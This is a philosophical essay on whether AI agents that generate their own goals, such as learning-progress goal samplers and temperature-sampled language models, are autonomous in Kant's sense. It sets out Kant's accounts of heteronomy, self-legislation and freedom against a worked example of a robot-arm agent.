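# Kant's autonomy, constitutivist theories of agency, and AI agents that generate their own goals

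## Agents that generate goals, and the question about self-governance

Autonomy means self-government, from the Greek *autos*, "self", and *nomos*, "law". Ancient writers used the word for cities that lived under their own laws. Immanuel Kant applied it to the will and made it the supreme principle of morality. AI engineers use the word more loosely, for machines that work without step-by-step instructions. Some also use it for programs that choose their own goals, which they call autotelic agents, from *autos* and *telos*, "end" or "goal".

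Unlike most programs, some AI agents can pick their own goals. Whether this brings them closer to autonomy in Kant's sense, or to agency as later philosophers have explained it, depends on what picking a goal involves. The mechanism for picking goals is simple enough to work through by hand.

### How an autotelic agent works

Autotelic agents mostly come from reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts itself to collect more of it. Ordinarily, an engineer writes one reward function for one task. In a common extension, the engineer gives the program many goals in turn, each with its own reward, whereas an autotelic agent sets its own goals.

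In their survey of the field, *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) define a goal as a compact code for a target, such as the coordinates where a block should end up, paired with a function that measures progress towards that target. They drew on the psychologists Elliot and Fryer, who define a goal as a representation of a future object that an organism is committed to approach or avoid. The engineering version keeps the representation and the future object but little of the commitment, because the program's movements depend on whichever code it currently holds. In this thin sense, a goal is a represented target that engineers train or prompt a system to reach, and having one does not imply having a will.

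The program begins with a goal space, the set of all goals it can represent. At the start of each episode (a single attempt, from a fresh scene to a time limit), it observes the scene, and a component called the goal sampler draws one goal from the space, usually according to a probability distribution. The goal-conditioned policy, a function that is normally a neural network, takes the goal and the current state of the scene and returns the next movement. The program runs this policy until the episode ends and stores what happened. It then computes its own reward by applying the goal's success measure to the stored steps. A learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that rewarded movements become more likely, and the program revises the figures it uses to sample goals before drawing the next one.

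Many of these programs also relabel their failures. If the arm was supposed to put a block at the left edge of the table and the block landed in the middle, the program can treat the episode as a successful attempt at the middle and learn from it. The program then needs much less practice. It would be odd to relabel an intention this way, because someone who set out for Paris and ended up in Lyon still intended to go to Paris.

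A program has to do little to be called "autotelic". Colas and colleagues list four things that a program might learn for itself: how to encode goals, which goals are valid, how often to draw each one, and how to measure success. They call a program autotelic as soon as it selects its goals, even if engineers supplied the encoding, the range of valid goals and the measure of success. *Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments* (Nisioti, Masquil and colleagues, 2022) likewise puts the reward function and the goal sampler inside the agent, and the agents in its experiments draw goals at random from a fixed list.

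Whether an AI agent generates "its own goals", in the engineers' sense, can depend on where they draw the agent's boundary. Agent57, a reinforcement-learning program discussed in the survey, selects a setting before each episode to balance two kinds of reward. Its developers never mentioned goals and described the selection as a technique separate from the agent. Colas and colleagues observe that if one reads the setting as a goal and counts the selecting mechanism as part of the agent, then Agent57 is autotelic. This reclassification requires no change to its code.

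### Learning progress and the example agent

A program that samples evenly from the goal space wastes most of its time on goals that are trivial or impossible. Favouring goals of middling difficulty helps, but this method can't distinguish a goal that the program achieves half the time by luck from one that it has half learned. Many designers therefore choose goals by learning progress, the recent change in the program's success rate on a kind of goal. That rate shows no lasting change when success depends on luck, or when the goal is already mastered or out of reach.

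Colas, Fournier and colleagues (2018), in *CURIOUS*, built a sampler of this type for a simulated robot arm facing two cubes. The arm could reach for a point, push a cube, pick it up and place it, or stack one cube on the other. In some runs, its goals also included pushing cubes beyond its reach. The program tested itself in about a tenth of its episodes and kept a running success rate for each kind of goal. It then chose kinds of goal in proportion to the absolute change in their success rates, but made some choices purely at random.

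A smaller agent of the same design makes a convenient test case for philosophical claims. It controls an arm over a table with some loose blocks and one block that somebody has glued down. It has three kinds of goal: pushing a block to a marked spot, stacking one block on another, and moving the glued block. It records a success rate for each kind over an earlier stretch of practice and over the latest stretch. (The glued block never moves. Its rate of 0.02 comes from the camera, which now and then misreads the block's position, so that the program credits itself with a success.) The chance p that it draws a given kind of goal next is

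p = e/3 + (1 − e) × (learning progress / total learning progress)

where e is the share of random draws, here 0.2, and the 3 stands for the three kinds of goal. Learning progress counts as positive whether the rate has risen or fallen.

The rate for pushing has risen from 0.90 to 0.91, a progress of 0.01, and the rate for stacking has risen from 0.30 to 0.50, a progress of 0.20. There has been no progress on the glued block, so the total is 0.21. Each kind of goal receives 0.2/3, or about 0.067, from the random share. Pushing receives a further 0.8 × 0.01/0.21, or about 0.038, and stacking a further 0.8 × 0.20/0.21, or about 0.762.

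| Kind of goal | Success rate before | Success rate now | Learning progress | Probability of the next draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a block | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.01 | about 0.10 |
| Stacking blocks | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | about 0.83 |
| Moving the glued block | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 | about 0.07 |

The example agent will therefore spend roughly five episodes in six on stacking, which an onlooker might describe as an interest in towers. The formula contains nothing about towers, so the agent will stop favoring stacking once the stacking rate levels off, whether at 0.95 or at 0.60. If the gripper wears down and the pushing rate drops from 0.91 to 0.71 while the stacking rate rises by another 0.20, both rates change by the same amount, and each goal gets about 0.47 of the draws. Because of the random share, the agent also keeps trying the glued block about once in fifteen episodes, which is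 wasteful here but would be useful if the glue gave way.

The method works as engineering. When Colas and colleagues shifted their robot's perception of one cube partway through training, the version that followed learning progress regained 95 per cent of its earlier performance in 43,000 episodes, against 78,000 for a version that chose goals at random. Its advantage also grew as they added impossible goals. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to an agent built on a small language model, in a simulated world where 80 per cent of the 25,000 goals were impossible. The share of goals chosen at random fell from 1 to 0.2 during training. Of the methods that were not given an expert's grouping of the goals, only MAGELLAN reached a 90 per cent success rate in every category of achievable goal.

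### What the designer fixed

In the example agent, the designer fixed the three kinds of goal, the test for success in each, the sampling formula, the value of e, the length of the stretches over which the program compares its success rates, and the algorithm that updates the policy. Practice determines the success rates, and through them the probabilities, as well as the skill stored in the policy. A random number generator determines each draw.

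Practice does make a difference. In *CURIOUS* the robot always learned to reach first and push second, but whether it then took up placing or stacking varied from run to run, because a few lucky early successes led it to practice one of them more. Two copies of one program can end up with different histories of "interests", but they still share the formula, and neither can revise it. Colas and colleagues sum up their outlook as an instruction to the agent, "do whatever you want, but be curious", in which the order to be curious fixes what "want" can mean.

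Other agents leave less to the designer. Some learn their own measures of success. One of these, IMAGINE, recombines words from the descriptions of goals it has encountered to describe new ones. Language-model agents can write whole tasks for themselves, but *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) acknowledges that they always do so within limits set by their implementation or standing instructions. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) points out that, in this family of methods, an engineered signal or generator still defines what counts as progress, whether that is novelty, prediction error or learning progress.

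The fact that somebody else built such agents' curiosity does not by itself show that they cannot govern themselves. Evolution, parents and schools shape human curiosity, so if an origin outside the agent were enough to rule out self-governance, it would rule it out for people too. The designer's list still matters because it shows that the sampler only selects the next target and has no bearing on how the agent stands towards any target it gets.

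### Will, end and law

Kant's terms mostly concern that second matter. In the *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he remarks that everything in nature works according to laws, but only a rational being can act according to its *representation* of laws, that is, on principles. He calls this capacity a will. A falling block conforms to the law of gravity without any idea of it, whereas a woman who keeps a promise because she believes one ought to keep promises acts on her idea of a law. The example agent conforms to its sampling formula, but nothing in its code represents the formula as a rule it ought to follow.

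A maxim is the principle on which someone actually acts, roughly "I will do this, in these circumstances, for that end", so it includes more than the end. Two traders may both seek a profit but act on different maxims, one to deal honestly with every customer and the other to cheat those who will not notice.

In *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics* (1797), Kant explains an end as an object of free choice whose representation determines a being to act so as to bring it about. He adds that one person can force another to do things that serve an end, but cannot force her to have the end, because making an end one's own is an act of freedom. An engineer can give the example agent a goal by writing a few numbers into its memory, or by leaving the sampler to write them, but nobody could give anyone an end that way. So even if a program sets its own goals, it doesn't follow that it sets its own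 ends. A machine might conceivably have ends as well, but that claim would need a separate argument.

Kant uses "inclination" for desire insofar as it depends on sensation, and he thinks it always indicates a need. Hunger and the wish for a warm room are both inclinations.

The will is autonomous when it is a law to itself, independently of the objects it wills. It is heteronomous when it takes its law from an object it desires, even if the desire is entirely its own. On this definition, a man who does just what he most wants, uncoerced, may be heteronomous, though most people today, including most engineers, would call him autonomous.

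### Choosing what to pursue, or how one wills

In *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents*, Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues (2021) start from the Greek roots of "autonomy" and define it as deciding one's own rules. A few paragraphs later, they propose to equate it with the ability to set one's own goals and learn to reach them using one's own learning signals, an idea with a longer history in engineering. They reason that an agent that decided everything by itself, with no regard for anyone's needs, would be useless and perhaps dangerous, so they want a weaker notion that leaves room for teaching. This is harmless as a working definition in a laboratory, but goals are different from rules, and the older idea of autonomy was about rules.

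Self-governance might lie in choosing what to pursue, or in how one wills and who one is in willing it. Kant describes a man who is firmly set on some enjoyment, whatever the consequences, but gives it up at once, though very reluctantly, when he finds that pursuing it would mean neglecting an official duty or a sick father. The man did not choose his father's illness, and his office probably sets most of his tasks. Kant nevertheless holds that he proves his freedom in the highest degree, because he cannot resist the call of duty. This would be a perverse thing to say if self-governance meant choosing one's own goals, since the man has just given up the goal he chose.

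If a technician typed in the example agent's goals in place of the goal sampler, in the same proportions and just as randomly, the policy, rewards and towers would stay the same. The agent would lose what made it autonomous if self-governance consists in choosing what to pursue. But if self-governance consists in the manner of willing, the agent would lose none of it, because the sampler never supplied it. On that view, a person who works under orders all day may be fully self-governing.

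Constitutivism is the view that norms of action follow from what it is to act, or to be an agent. The philosophers Christine Korsgaard, David Velleman and Paul Katsafanas have developed different versions of it. If this view is right, the manner of willing determines whether a system acts at all, as well as whether it governs itself well. A system that fell wholly outside those norms would not be acting, however many goals it generated.

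## Kant in 1785: autonomy, and why acting on one's own desires is heteronomy

Kant introduces autonomy in the second section of the *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* by criticizing his predecessors. They had noticed that duty binds people to laws, but had not considered that these laws might come from a person's own will and still hold for everyone. So they looked for some interest, a reward or a threat, that would make people obey. Kant thought nothing they found this way could be duty.

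A few pages later, Kant defines autonomy as the will's being a law to itself, whatever its objects. An object here is anything a person might want to bring about, such as a full purse, a friend's recovery or a skill of her own. From this definition Kant derives the principle that one should act only on maxims that one can, in the same act of willing, also will as universal laws. A will is heteronomous when it seeks its law anywhere other than in the fitness of its maxims to be universal laws. The object then gives the law, he writes, through its relation to the will, instead of the will giving the law to itself. Kant defines both terms by where the will gets its law, without mentioning who chose the goal.

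### From duty to the form of a maxim

It isn't obvious why a will that takes its rule from something it wants should fall short of self-government. Kant's argument runs through the *Groundwork* and, more compactly, through the opening theorems of the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788). It goes roughly like this:

1. A moral law holds unconditionally, for every rational being, whatever that being happens to want.
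2. An object can give the will a rule only because the agent desires the object.
3. A rule of that kind holds only on condition of the desire.
4. So no rule that a will takes from an object can be a moral law.
5. If one sets aside the object of a maxim, what remains is its form, its fitness to serve as a law for everyone.
6. So a will that acts on a moral law must choose its maxims by their form.

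Kant takes the first premise from ordinary moral thinking. He says everyone must admit that a moral law carries absolute necessity, and that "You ought not to lie" would also hold for rational beings who were not human. The obligation therefore can't be grounded in human nature or in anyone's circumstances.

Lying also illustrates the third premise. Someone who tells the truth to keep his good name follows a conditional rule, which no longer applies when he can lie without anyone finding out. Someone who thinks he ought not to lie even if it would bring him no disgrace follows a rule without that condition. Theorem I of the second *Critique* adds that people learn only from experience which objects please them. Kant remarks that even if they all wanted the same things, their agreement would be accidental and so couldn't make a law.

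*Kant on Autonomy of the Will* (Schaab 2022) explains the step to form with an example from the first part of the *Groundwork*. Two men relieve someone's suffering, one because the suffering pains him and the other, who feels no sympathy, because it is his duty. Kant thinks that only the second action has moral worth. Both men have the same purpose, so the purpose can't explain the difference, and Kant locates it in the maxim. But the maxim can't owe its worth to a particular law about suffering, since the will would then need a further reason to adopt that law. Only the idea of lawfulness itself is left to guide the second man.

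The argument depends heavily on its second premise. W. D. Ross, the British philosopher whom Schaab uses for contrast, agreed that duties bind us regardless of what we want, but he thought they belong to the fundamental nature of the universe and denied that the will is a law to itself. If Ross was right, someone could see that a promise binds her and keep it for that reason, moved neither by a desire nor by the form of her maxim. Kant answers that an object outside the will can determine it only through an inclination. He asserts this more than he argues for it, and he can't defend it by saying that only inclination moves us, because he thinks respect for the law does too. Anyone who believes that a plain fact about a promise can move a person directly will reject the argument at this point.

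The conclusion is also conditional. Kant says that this part of his book is only analytic, meaning it shows that whoever takes morality to be real, rather than a "chimerical idea", must also accept autonomy. He leaves the question of whether anybody is in fact autonomous to the third part, where he worries about arguing in a circle from freedom to the moral law and back. In 1788 he wrote that the moral law cannot be given a justification and does not need one, and he called our consciousness of it a "fact of reason".

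### Pleasure and self-love

Theorem II puts all rules that rest on an object of desire into one class, that of self-love or one's own happiness. Critics have read this as hedonism, the view that, duty aside, people want things only for the pleasure they expect from them. Kant's text gives this reading considerable support. He describes a man who returns an instructive book unread so as not to miss a hunt, though he will never get it again, and who leaves in the middle of a fine speech so as not to be late for a meal. Kant thinks the man can rank such different things because he asks only how much pleasure each will bring, for how long, and how easily he can get it.

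This would be false as an account of what people want. A father at his daughter's hospital bedside wants her to live, and he would refuse a pill that would make him happily believe she had lived.

The philosopher Andrews Reath, in a 1989 essay on hedonism and heteronomy, defended Kant by arguing that pleasure helps to explain how inclinations arise but need not be their aim. On his reading, rules of self-love form one class because an agent who follows them treats his own inclinations as the final authority. This fits the *Groundwork*, where Kant denies moral worth to the actions of people who help others with real joy and without vanity or self-interest. It fits the man with the book less well, since he compares expected pleasures.

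The formality argument holds whatever part pleasure plays in desire, because it requires only that the imperative depend on a desire. "Look after her, if you want her to live" does not apply to a father who no longer cares whether she lives.

### Why one's own desires count as foreign

The impulse that governs a heteronomous will is the person's own, although Kant calls it foreign and "heteronomy" sounds like rule by somebody else. He explains that when an object supplies the rule, I ought to do one thing because I will something else, and there must then be a further law in me by which I will that other thing. This further law is the fact that I am built to be attracted to objects of this sort, so that, in Orr's very literal translation, *Groundlaying toward the Metaphysics of Morals*, "nature strictly speaking gives the law".

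Kant extends this to the pleasures of the mind. He says it makes no difference whether the impulse comes from sensibility or from understanding and reason, which by their nature take delight in exercising themselves on an object. A mathematician who works on a proof purely because she loves the problem is, in this respect, in the same position as a hungry man going to dinner. Nobody else has told her what to do, and she may feel most herself when she does it, but the rule still holds only because of how she is made. Schaab, following the Kant scholar Karl Ameriks, concludes more generally that for Kant, freedom from manipulation and compulsion isn't enough; the will must also be able to act independently of those parts of our empirical nature that we would ordinarily regard as expressing who we are.

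Kant's list of rival moral theories also includes both internal and external sources of morality. He classes as heteronomous the theories that base morality on happiness, moral feeling, perfection or the will of God. Only the last makes another being the source of the rule, and moral feeling is clearly internal to the agent.

A rule from outside can be compatible with autonomy. A child may learn from her parents not to lie, but she acts autonomously if she keeps to the rule years later because she sees that a maxim of lying when convenient could not hold for everyone.

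A person can act heteronomously without doing wrong. The sympathetic helper does what duty requires, and Kant calls his conduct amiable. The problem is that he helps only as long as his sympathy happens to move him to.

### Tracing the goal of stacking back to its condition

Suppose the example agent's goal sampler has just drawn "stack the blocks", as it usually does while the success rate for stacking is changing fastest. As a rule for action, this amounts to "stack, if stacking is where success is changing fastest". Only a will can be heteronomous, and the agent may not have one, but its rule has the structure Kant describes, in which one thing is to be done because of something else. Learning progress has the same role here as expected pleasure has for the man with the book. It is the single measure by which the program compares pushing with stacking, and it counts the same whichever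 task produces it.

The obvious objection is that someone other than the agent chose the standard for selecting its goals. Suppose, then, that the engineers add a component that writes and tests sampling formulas. After a month of trials, it settles, without any hints, on a formula that favours learning progress. Many engineers would say that the agent had become more autonomous, because it now wrote its own objective as well as sampling its own goals.

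On Kant's account, one would have to ask how the component settled on that formula. If it kept the one that had opened up the most new skills, then new skills are the object, and the rule reads "favour learning progress, if that opens up new skills". The rule is still conditional, with the condition now one level up. If the component picked the formula at random, the choice depends on no object, but it also follows no principle, and Kant denies that freedom is lawless. The engineers could add a third level that chooses the standard for choosing formulas, and then a fourth, but each level would also choose either for the sake of some object or at random. Writing its own objective would change much of the agent's history and make its behaviour harder to predict, but it would not make any of its rules unconditional.

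The same holds for people. Someone may decide to learn to love opera and succeed after years of effort. She has then produced one of her own desires, but "go to the opera" still binds her only as long as she wants what it offers.

The agent would need a rule for adopting objectives whose authority did not depend on any result, such as adopting only objectives that it could also will every agent involved to adopt. A programmer could easily write a filter like that. The agent's choices would then conform to the rule, but Kant requires a being that acts on its own idea of the rule.

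### What the will legislates

The regress of formulas has a close counterpart in Kant scholarship. Most interpreters have taken Kant to claim that we give ourselves the Moral Law, the highest principle of morality, and many of them also take him to claim that it binds us because we give it to ourselves. In *Autonomy Without Paradox*, Kleingeld and Willaschek (2019) found this reading on both sides of the main dispute about his ethics. Constructivists trace moral requirements to the workings of practical reason, while realists think that these requirements hold independently of anything we will.

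If an act of self-legislation makes the law binding, the law binds only conditionally, and a second act could seemingly repeal it. Terry Pinkard, a scholar of German idealism, stated this difficulty as what critics call the "Kantian paradox". To impose a principle on myself, I need a reason. If I already had that reason, I did not impose it on myself, yet Kant is supposed to hold that nothing binds me unless I have imposed it. The component that wrote its own formula was in the same position, since it either had a prior standard for choosing the formula or had none.

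Defenders of the standard reading have qualified it in several ways. Some point out that Kant distinguishes the author of a law's content from the author of its obligation, so we need not have invented what morality requires, but this leaves open whether we make it binding. Others say that the legislating self is reason as such, not any particular person. This removes the suggestion that the law depends on someone's whim, but the more impersonal and timeless the lawgiver becomes, the harder it is to see what act it could have performed. Allen Wood treats talk of legislation as just a way of regarding a law that binds us independently of anything we do.

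Kleingeld and Willaschek reject the assumption, shared by all these proposals, that the Moral Law is self-legislated. They argue that Kant never clearly states this. He speaks of legislation in connection with particular moral laws, such as the law against lying or the law to promote other people's happiness. We arrive at these laws by using the Moral Law as a test. It requires us to choose our maxims as if we were making laws for everyone, ourselves included. On their reading, Kant calls the Moral Law the principle of autonomy because it commands autonomy, not because it results from autonomy.

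Their case depends on close reading. When Kant introduces the idea, he writes that we must view the will as self-legislating. He explains that it legislates "through all its maxims", which would be a strange way to enact the very law that tests maxims. In the whole *Groundwork* he uses "autonomy" 25 times, "self-legislating" once and the noun "self-legislation" never. In the third part, where he asks why the Moral Law binds us, he doesn't mention self-legislation. He says there that the law interests us because it is valid, not the other way around.

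Kleingeld and Willaschek compare the Moral Law's standing to that of the principle of non-contradiction. Other judgments rest on that principle, but it rests on nothing more basic, and nobody enacted it. If the Moral Law has the same standing in practical reasoning, then neither we nor anyone else legislated it, and Pinkard's dilemma doesn't arise. The paradox doesn't arise for particular laws either, because a law such as the one against lying gets its force from the test rather than from an act of will, so no act of will can repeal it.

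The "as if" has a political model. Kant lectured on natural law in the summer of 1784, while he was writing the *Groundwork*. Kleingeld (2018), in *Moral Autonomy as Political Analogy*, found the same two levels in a student's transcript of the lectures. Kant taught that the state rests on the idea of an original contract, which no one ever signed, and that a ruler's law is right if it could have arisen from everyone's agreement. The contract is the test for the laws that the ruler makes, just as the Moral Law is the test for the maxims that we regard as laws.

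One passage counts against this reading. Kant writes that the fitness of a good will's maxims to be universal laws is the sole law that every rational being's will "imposes on itself". Kleingeld and Willaschek concede that he seems to mean the Moral Law. They reply that one can impose a law on oneself, in the sense of submitting to it, without having legislated it. Kant may be using "imposes" in that sense, but the sentence alone does not suggest it.

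Bernstein (2023), in *Autonomy and Objective Moral Constructivism*, defends John Rawls, whom she took Kleingeld and Willaschek to have accused of reading Kant paradoxically. She argues that Rawls's published lectures already presented the Moral Law as a basic principle of reason that no act of will makes binding. She also complains that Kleingeld and Willaschek never define "legislate" or "the will", and that they confuse questions about the law with questions about obligation. Kleingeld (2023), in *Self-Legislation and the Apriority of the Moral Law*, replies that she and Willaschek had not criticised Rawls's reading of Kant, and that Bernstein had not challenged their main thesis and had even praised their readings of the passages. The reply is fair, but the complaint about undefined terms has some force, because the awkward passage depends heavily on the difference between imposing a law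 and legislating one.

Kleingeld also claims that Kant had good reasons to let the principle of autonomy disappear from his later writings. Baiasu (2023), in *How Far Do We Self-legislate?*, argues that even if Kant did abandon the principle, he had no need to.

Thorpe and Demirli (2024) accept the point about particular laws and build on it in *Three aspects of Kantian Autonomy*. They argue that the basic notion of autonomy is the capacity to give laws that bind other people as well as oneself, as a citizen does in a republic. A will alone in the universe could not be autonomous in this sense, and neither could an agent that wrote an objective meant to apply only to itself.

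The dispute also affects how far constitutivists can rely on Kant. Schaab suggests that the Moral Law is the constitutive principle of willing, so that someone who did not acknowledge it as binding would not be exercising a will at all. Kleingeld and Willaschek deny that Kant grounds the law in what it takes to be an agent, because on their reading he doesn't ground it in anything. In her later reply, Kleingeld adds that on Kant's view a being without the Moral Law could reason and act for reasons, but could not do good or evil. If she is right, Kant leaves room for a competent agent that isn't autonomous.

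### Answering for what one does from desire

Suppose a clerk takes money from the till because he wants a new coat. If his will took its rule from the coat, and his nature made him want the coat, he might argue that nature was responsible for the theft.

Kant doesn't accept the plea. Towards the end of the *Groundwork*, he writes that a person is not responsible for having inclinations, but is responsible for letting them influence his maxims against the moral law. The clerk could not help wanting the coat, but he chose to make "take what you want when nobody is looking" his principle.

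This makes sense only if a person can have autonomy and fail to exercise it. Schaab distinguishes three things that Kant calls autonomy: a property of the will, a principle that we ought to follow and a psychological capacity. The clerk violates the principle but keeps the capacity. If heteronomy meant losing the capacity, only good people would be responsible for their actions. When Kant writes that a free will and a will under moral laws are the same, "under" means subject to them, and a person can be subject to a law while breaking it. He says that even the most hardened scoundrel recognises the law's authority while breaking it.

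Some of Kant's wording in 1785 makes his view harder to defend. He also describes natural necessity as a heteronomy of causes, in which something else always makes the cause act. If desire worked on the clerk like that, we could not blame him for anything. In the 1790s Kant separated the will, which gives the law, from the power of choice, which can adopt a maxim against it.

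## Kant's account of freedom, and why random choice does not supply it

If the clerk is to blame for taking the money, he must have been able to leave it in the till. But he is part of nature, and Kant believed that every event in nature follows from earlier ones according to fixed laws. Kant had been working on this conflict since the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), where it is the third of four "antinomies", pairs of opposed claims, each with a seemingly sound proof. On Kant's account, a program doesn't become free by picking its goals partly at random, even though its next choice then doesn't follow from its record of successes.

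### Beginning a series of events

The thesis of the Third Antinomy is that natural causes can't be the only kind. If they were, each event would follow from an earlier state. That state must itself have come about at some time, since if it had always existed, so would its effect. It therefore needs an earlier cause, which needs another, and the series of causes is never complete. But by the law of nature, nothing happens without a sufficient cause. Kant concludes that some cause must be able to start a series of events without anything earlier determining it to do so. He calls this power absolute spontaneity, or transcendental freedom. In his example, if I freely get up from a chair, a new series of events begins with my act.

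The proof is weaker than it looks because each event could have a sufficient cause immediately before it even if the series of causes had no first member.

The antithesis is that there is no such freedom. A spontaneous cause would pass from rest to action with no connection between the two states, and experience depends on such connections. Such freedom would release us from constraint, but also from the guidance of every rule, and if it followed laws, it would just be part of nature. Lawlessness is a serious charge against any theory of self-government. Kant answered in the *Groundwork* that a free will does have a law, the Moral Law, which is not a law of nature.

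Kant defines practical freedom, a more modest kind, as the will's independence from being necessitated by sensuous impulses. He thinks hunger determines what an animal does, whereas a person can feel hungry and still not eat. In his solution to the antinomy, Kant claims that practical freedom would disappear without transcendental freedom, because saying that the clerk ought to have left the money assumes that the causes at work in him did not determine what he did. Near the end of the same book, however, he says that experience shows us practical freedom, and he sets the transcendental question aside as speculative. Scholars still argue about whether the two passages are consistent. If the later passage is right, a machine might conceivably have practical freedom without transcendental freedom.

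Kant's solution is that the thesis and antithesis may both be true. Things in space and time are appearances, meaning things as beings like us experience them. Considered in themselves, they need not be in time. Earlier events fully determine the theft as an appearance, but the theft may also have a ground outside time, in the clerk as he is in himself. Kant claimed to have shown only that this involves no contradiction, not that anyone is free.

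### The turnspit

Many philosophers have preferred a simpler account, in which an action is free if its causes lie inside the agent. In this sense, a projectile in flight moves freely because nothing is pushing it any longer, and a clock moves freely because it moves its own hands. A person would be free whenever his own ideas and desires moved him.

In 1788, Kant called this view of freedom a "wretched subterfuge". The clerk's desire for the coat has causes in his earlier life, those causes have earlier ones, and by the time he stands at the till none of that past is in his power. It makes no difference whether the causes are inside or outside him, or whether they are instincts or thoughts. Leibniz had spoken of a spiritual automaton, a mechanism driven by ideas instead of matter. Kant says that if our freedom were no more than this, it would be no better than that of a turnspit, a device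 that turns roasting meat by itself once it has been wound up.

Engineers can make Agent57 autotelic by counting its selection mechanism as part of the agent, but Kant's turnspit shows why he would not have considered this freedom. If the example agent's goal sampler is part of the agent, the cause of its next goal is internal, but only as a spring is internal to a clock. Removing the designer would not make the agent free either. Kant imagines that his own existence depends on no foreign cause, not even God, and concludes that he would be no freer, because each of his acts would still follow from a past he could not change.

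Exempting some acts from the law of causes would not preserve freedom either. Kant says it would leave the agent to "blind chance". He also denies that free conduct must be hard to predict. He says that if we knew all of a man's motives and everything that could influence them, we could predict his conduct as surely as an eclipse and still maintain that he was free.

### Taking an incentive into a maxim

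A freedom outside time is hard to picture, but Kant describes free choice in more familiar terms in *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793). He writes that an incentive can move a free power of choice only if the person has taken it up into his maxim, meaning he has made it his rule to act on that incentive. The Kant scholar Henry Allison named this the Incorporation Thesis.

Kant thinks that a desire, however strong, gives a person only something he could act on. A clerk who wants a coat steals from the till only when he treats that desire as a good enough reason. Kant's account competes with a picture of the mind as a pair of scales, in which desires are weights and the heaviest one wins. On that picture, the clerk steals because his desire for the coat outweighs his fear of being caught.

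The thesis seems false of someone who absent-mindedly eats a whole bowl of peanuts while talking. Its defenders can reply that people rarely put their maxims into words, and that we may be able to identify a person's maxim only from what they would say if challenged. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the thesis hard to test, since defenders can attribute an unspoken maxim to any intentional act.

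### Changing the seed

Computers usually get their random numbers from a pseudo-random generator, which starts from a number called the seed and computes the rest by fixed arithmetic, so the same seed always gives the same sequence. To match the example agent's probabilities, its sampler might use numbers between 0 and 1, selecting pushing if the number is below 0.10, stacking if it is between 0.10 and 0.93, and the glued block if it is higher.

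Suppose that one seed makes the next number 0.41 and another makes it 0.96. With 0.41 the arm stacks blocks, and with 0.96 it tugs at the glued block. The success rates, the learning progress and the probabilities are the same either way. Christian List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, notes that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else. Here, the only explanation for why the agent chose the glued block over stacking is that the number was 0.96 and not 0.41. But 0.96 isn't a reason to choose the glued block. Everything in the program that might pass for a reason favoured stacking just as strongly in both cases.

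People sometimes choose at random too. A couple who can't decide between two restaurants may toss a coin, and we would still call them free. They have a reason to toss it, since they are hungry and both restaurants are good. In Kant's terms, they have made it their maxim to let the coin settle such choices. There is also a reason for the example agent's share of random choices, since the glue might one day give way. But that reason belongs to the designer, who could explain and reconsider it, while the program only applies the number 0.2.

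Over thousands of episodes, the draws help to give each copy of the program its own history, but the numbers behind them favoured nothing.

### Sampling temperature in a language model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a score, converts the scores into probabilities and draws one. A setting called the temperature, T, controls how far the draw favours high scores:

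probability of a token = exp(score/T) / sum of exp(score/T) over all tokens

Suppose an agent built on such a model is naming its next task, and the only possible words are "stack", with a score of 2, and "push", with a score of 1. The agent names "stack" about 88 per cent of the time at a temperature of 0.5, 73 per cent at 1, and 62 per cent at 2. At zero, by convention, the program always picks the word with the highest score. Raising the temperature makes the agent name "push" more often, but the scores stay the same. If anything in the model amounts to weighing one task against another, it happens while the model computes the scores, before the temperature has any effect.

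Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that "randomness introduces indeterminacy, not authorship". He also makes the much stronger claim that language models do not choose at all, because statistical correlations govern their behaviour and they never recognise reasons as reasons. The facts about sampling don't establish this, since a model at zero temperature draws nothing at random and one can still ask whether it chooses. For this claim, Keshet relies on the fact that such models learn by predicting the next token. List, following the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann, replies that learning to predict well could produce internal states that work as beliefs, as a by-product, and that whether it has done so is largely an empirical question.

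Longer outputs complicate the argument about the seed, because each token the model draws becomes part of the text from which it computes the next scores. If the agent writes out its considerations before naming a task, one seed may lead it to a paragraph on the value of practising towers and another to a paragraph on worn grippers, so that its stated reasons differ along with its choice. This resembles human deliberation, in which it is often luck whether a particular consideration comes to mind. On Kant's view, a person's freedom lies in what she makes of a consideration once she has it. A different seed can give the model different considerations, but it can't make the model treat any of them as a reason.

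### Physical noise

A pseudo-random generator is deterministic, so anyone who knows the seed and the program can work out every draw in advance. Engineers could replace it with a sensor that registers radioactive decay, and then, as far as physicists know, nobody could predict the draws even in principle. But the sampler would still receive a number such as 0.41 or 0.96, and a draw of 0.96 would give the agent no more reason to choose the glued block than before.

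The absolute spontaneity Kant describes in the Third Antinomy is that of a cause that acts under a law of its own. Radioactive decay may look like this, since it starts a series of events that nothing earlier determined. But an event that simply happens without a determining cause is the "blind chance" that Kant said would be no help. He would have denied that such events occur in nature, though modern physics may have proved him wrong about that.

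Some philosophers, including Robert Kane, hold that free will needs indeterminism. Kane described a businesswoman who sees an assault while hurrying to an important meeting. She has reasons to stop and reasons to go on, and Kane supposes that undetermined events in her brain leave open which will prevail. Either way, she acts for a reason of her own. Many philosophers doubt that this indeterminism gives her more control than she would have without it. Even if it does, it only leaves open which of her existing reasons will prevail, and the example agent had no existing reason in favour of the glued block.

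### The standpoint of someone deciding

Readers of Kant disagree about what things in themselves are. Some take them to be a second set of objects behind the appearances, while others, including Allison, think they are the same objects considered in a different way. In *The Kantian Notion of Freedom and Autonomy of Artificial Agency*, Sahu (2021) complains that nobody has satisfactorily explained how transcendental freedom relates to the world of appearances.

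Defenders of the two-standpoint reading try to avoid the problem by making weaker metaphysical claims. Even with a perfect forecast of his brain, the clerk would still have to weigh the reasons for and against taking the money, and in doing so he would treat the decision as up to him. Kant writes in the *Groundwork* that a being who can act only under the idea of freedom is, for practical purposes, really free. A scientist who explains the theft afterwards takes a different standpoint and treats it as an event like any other.

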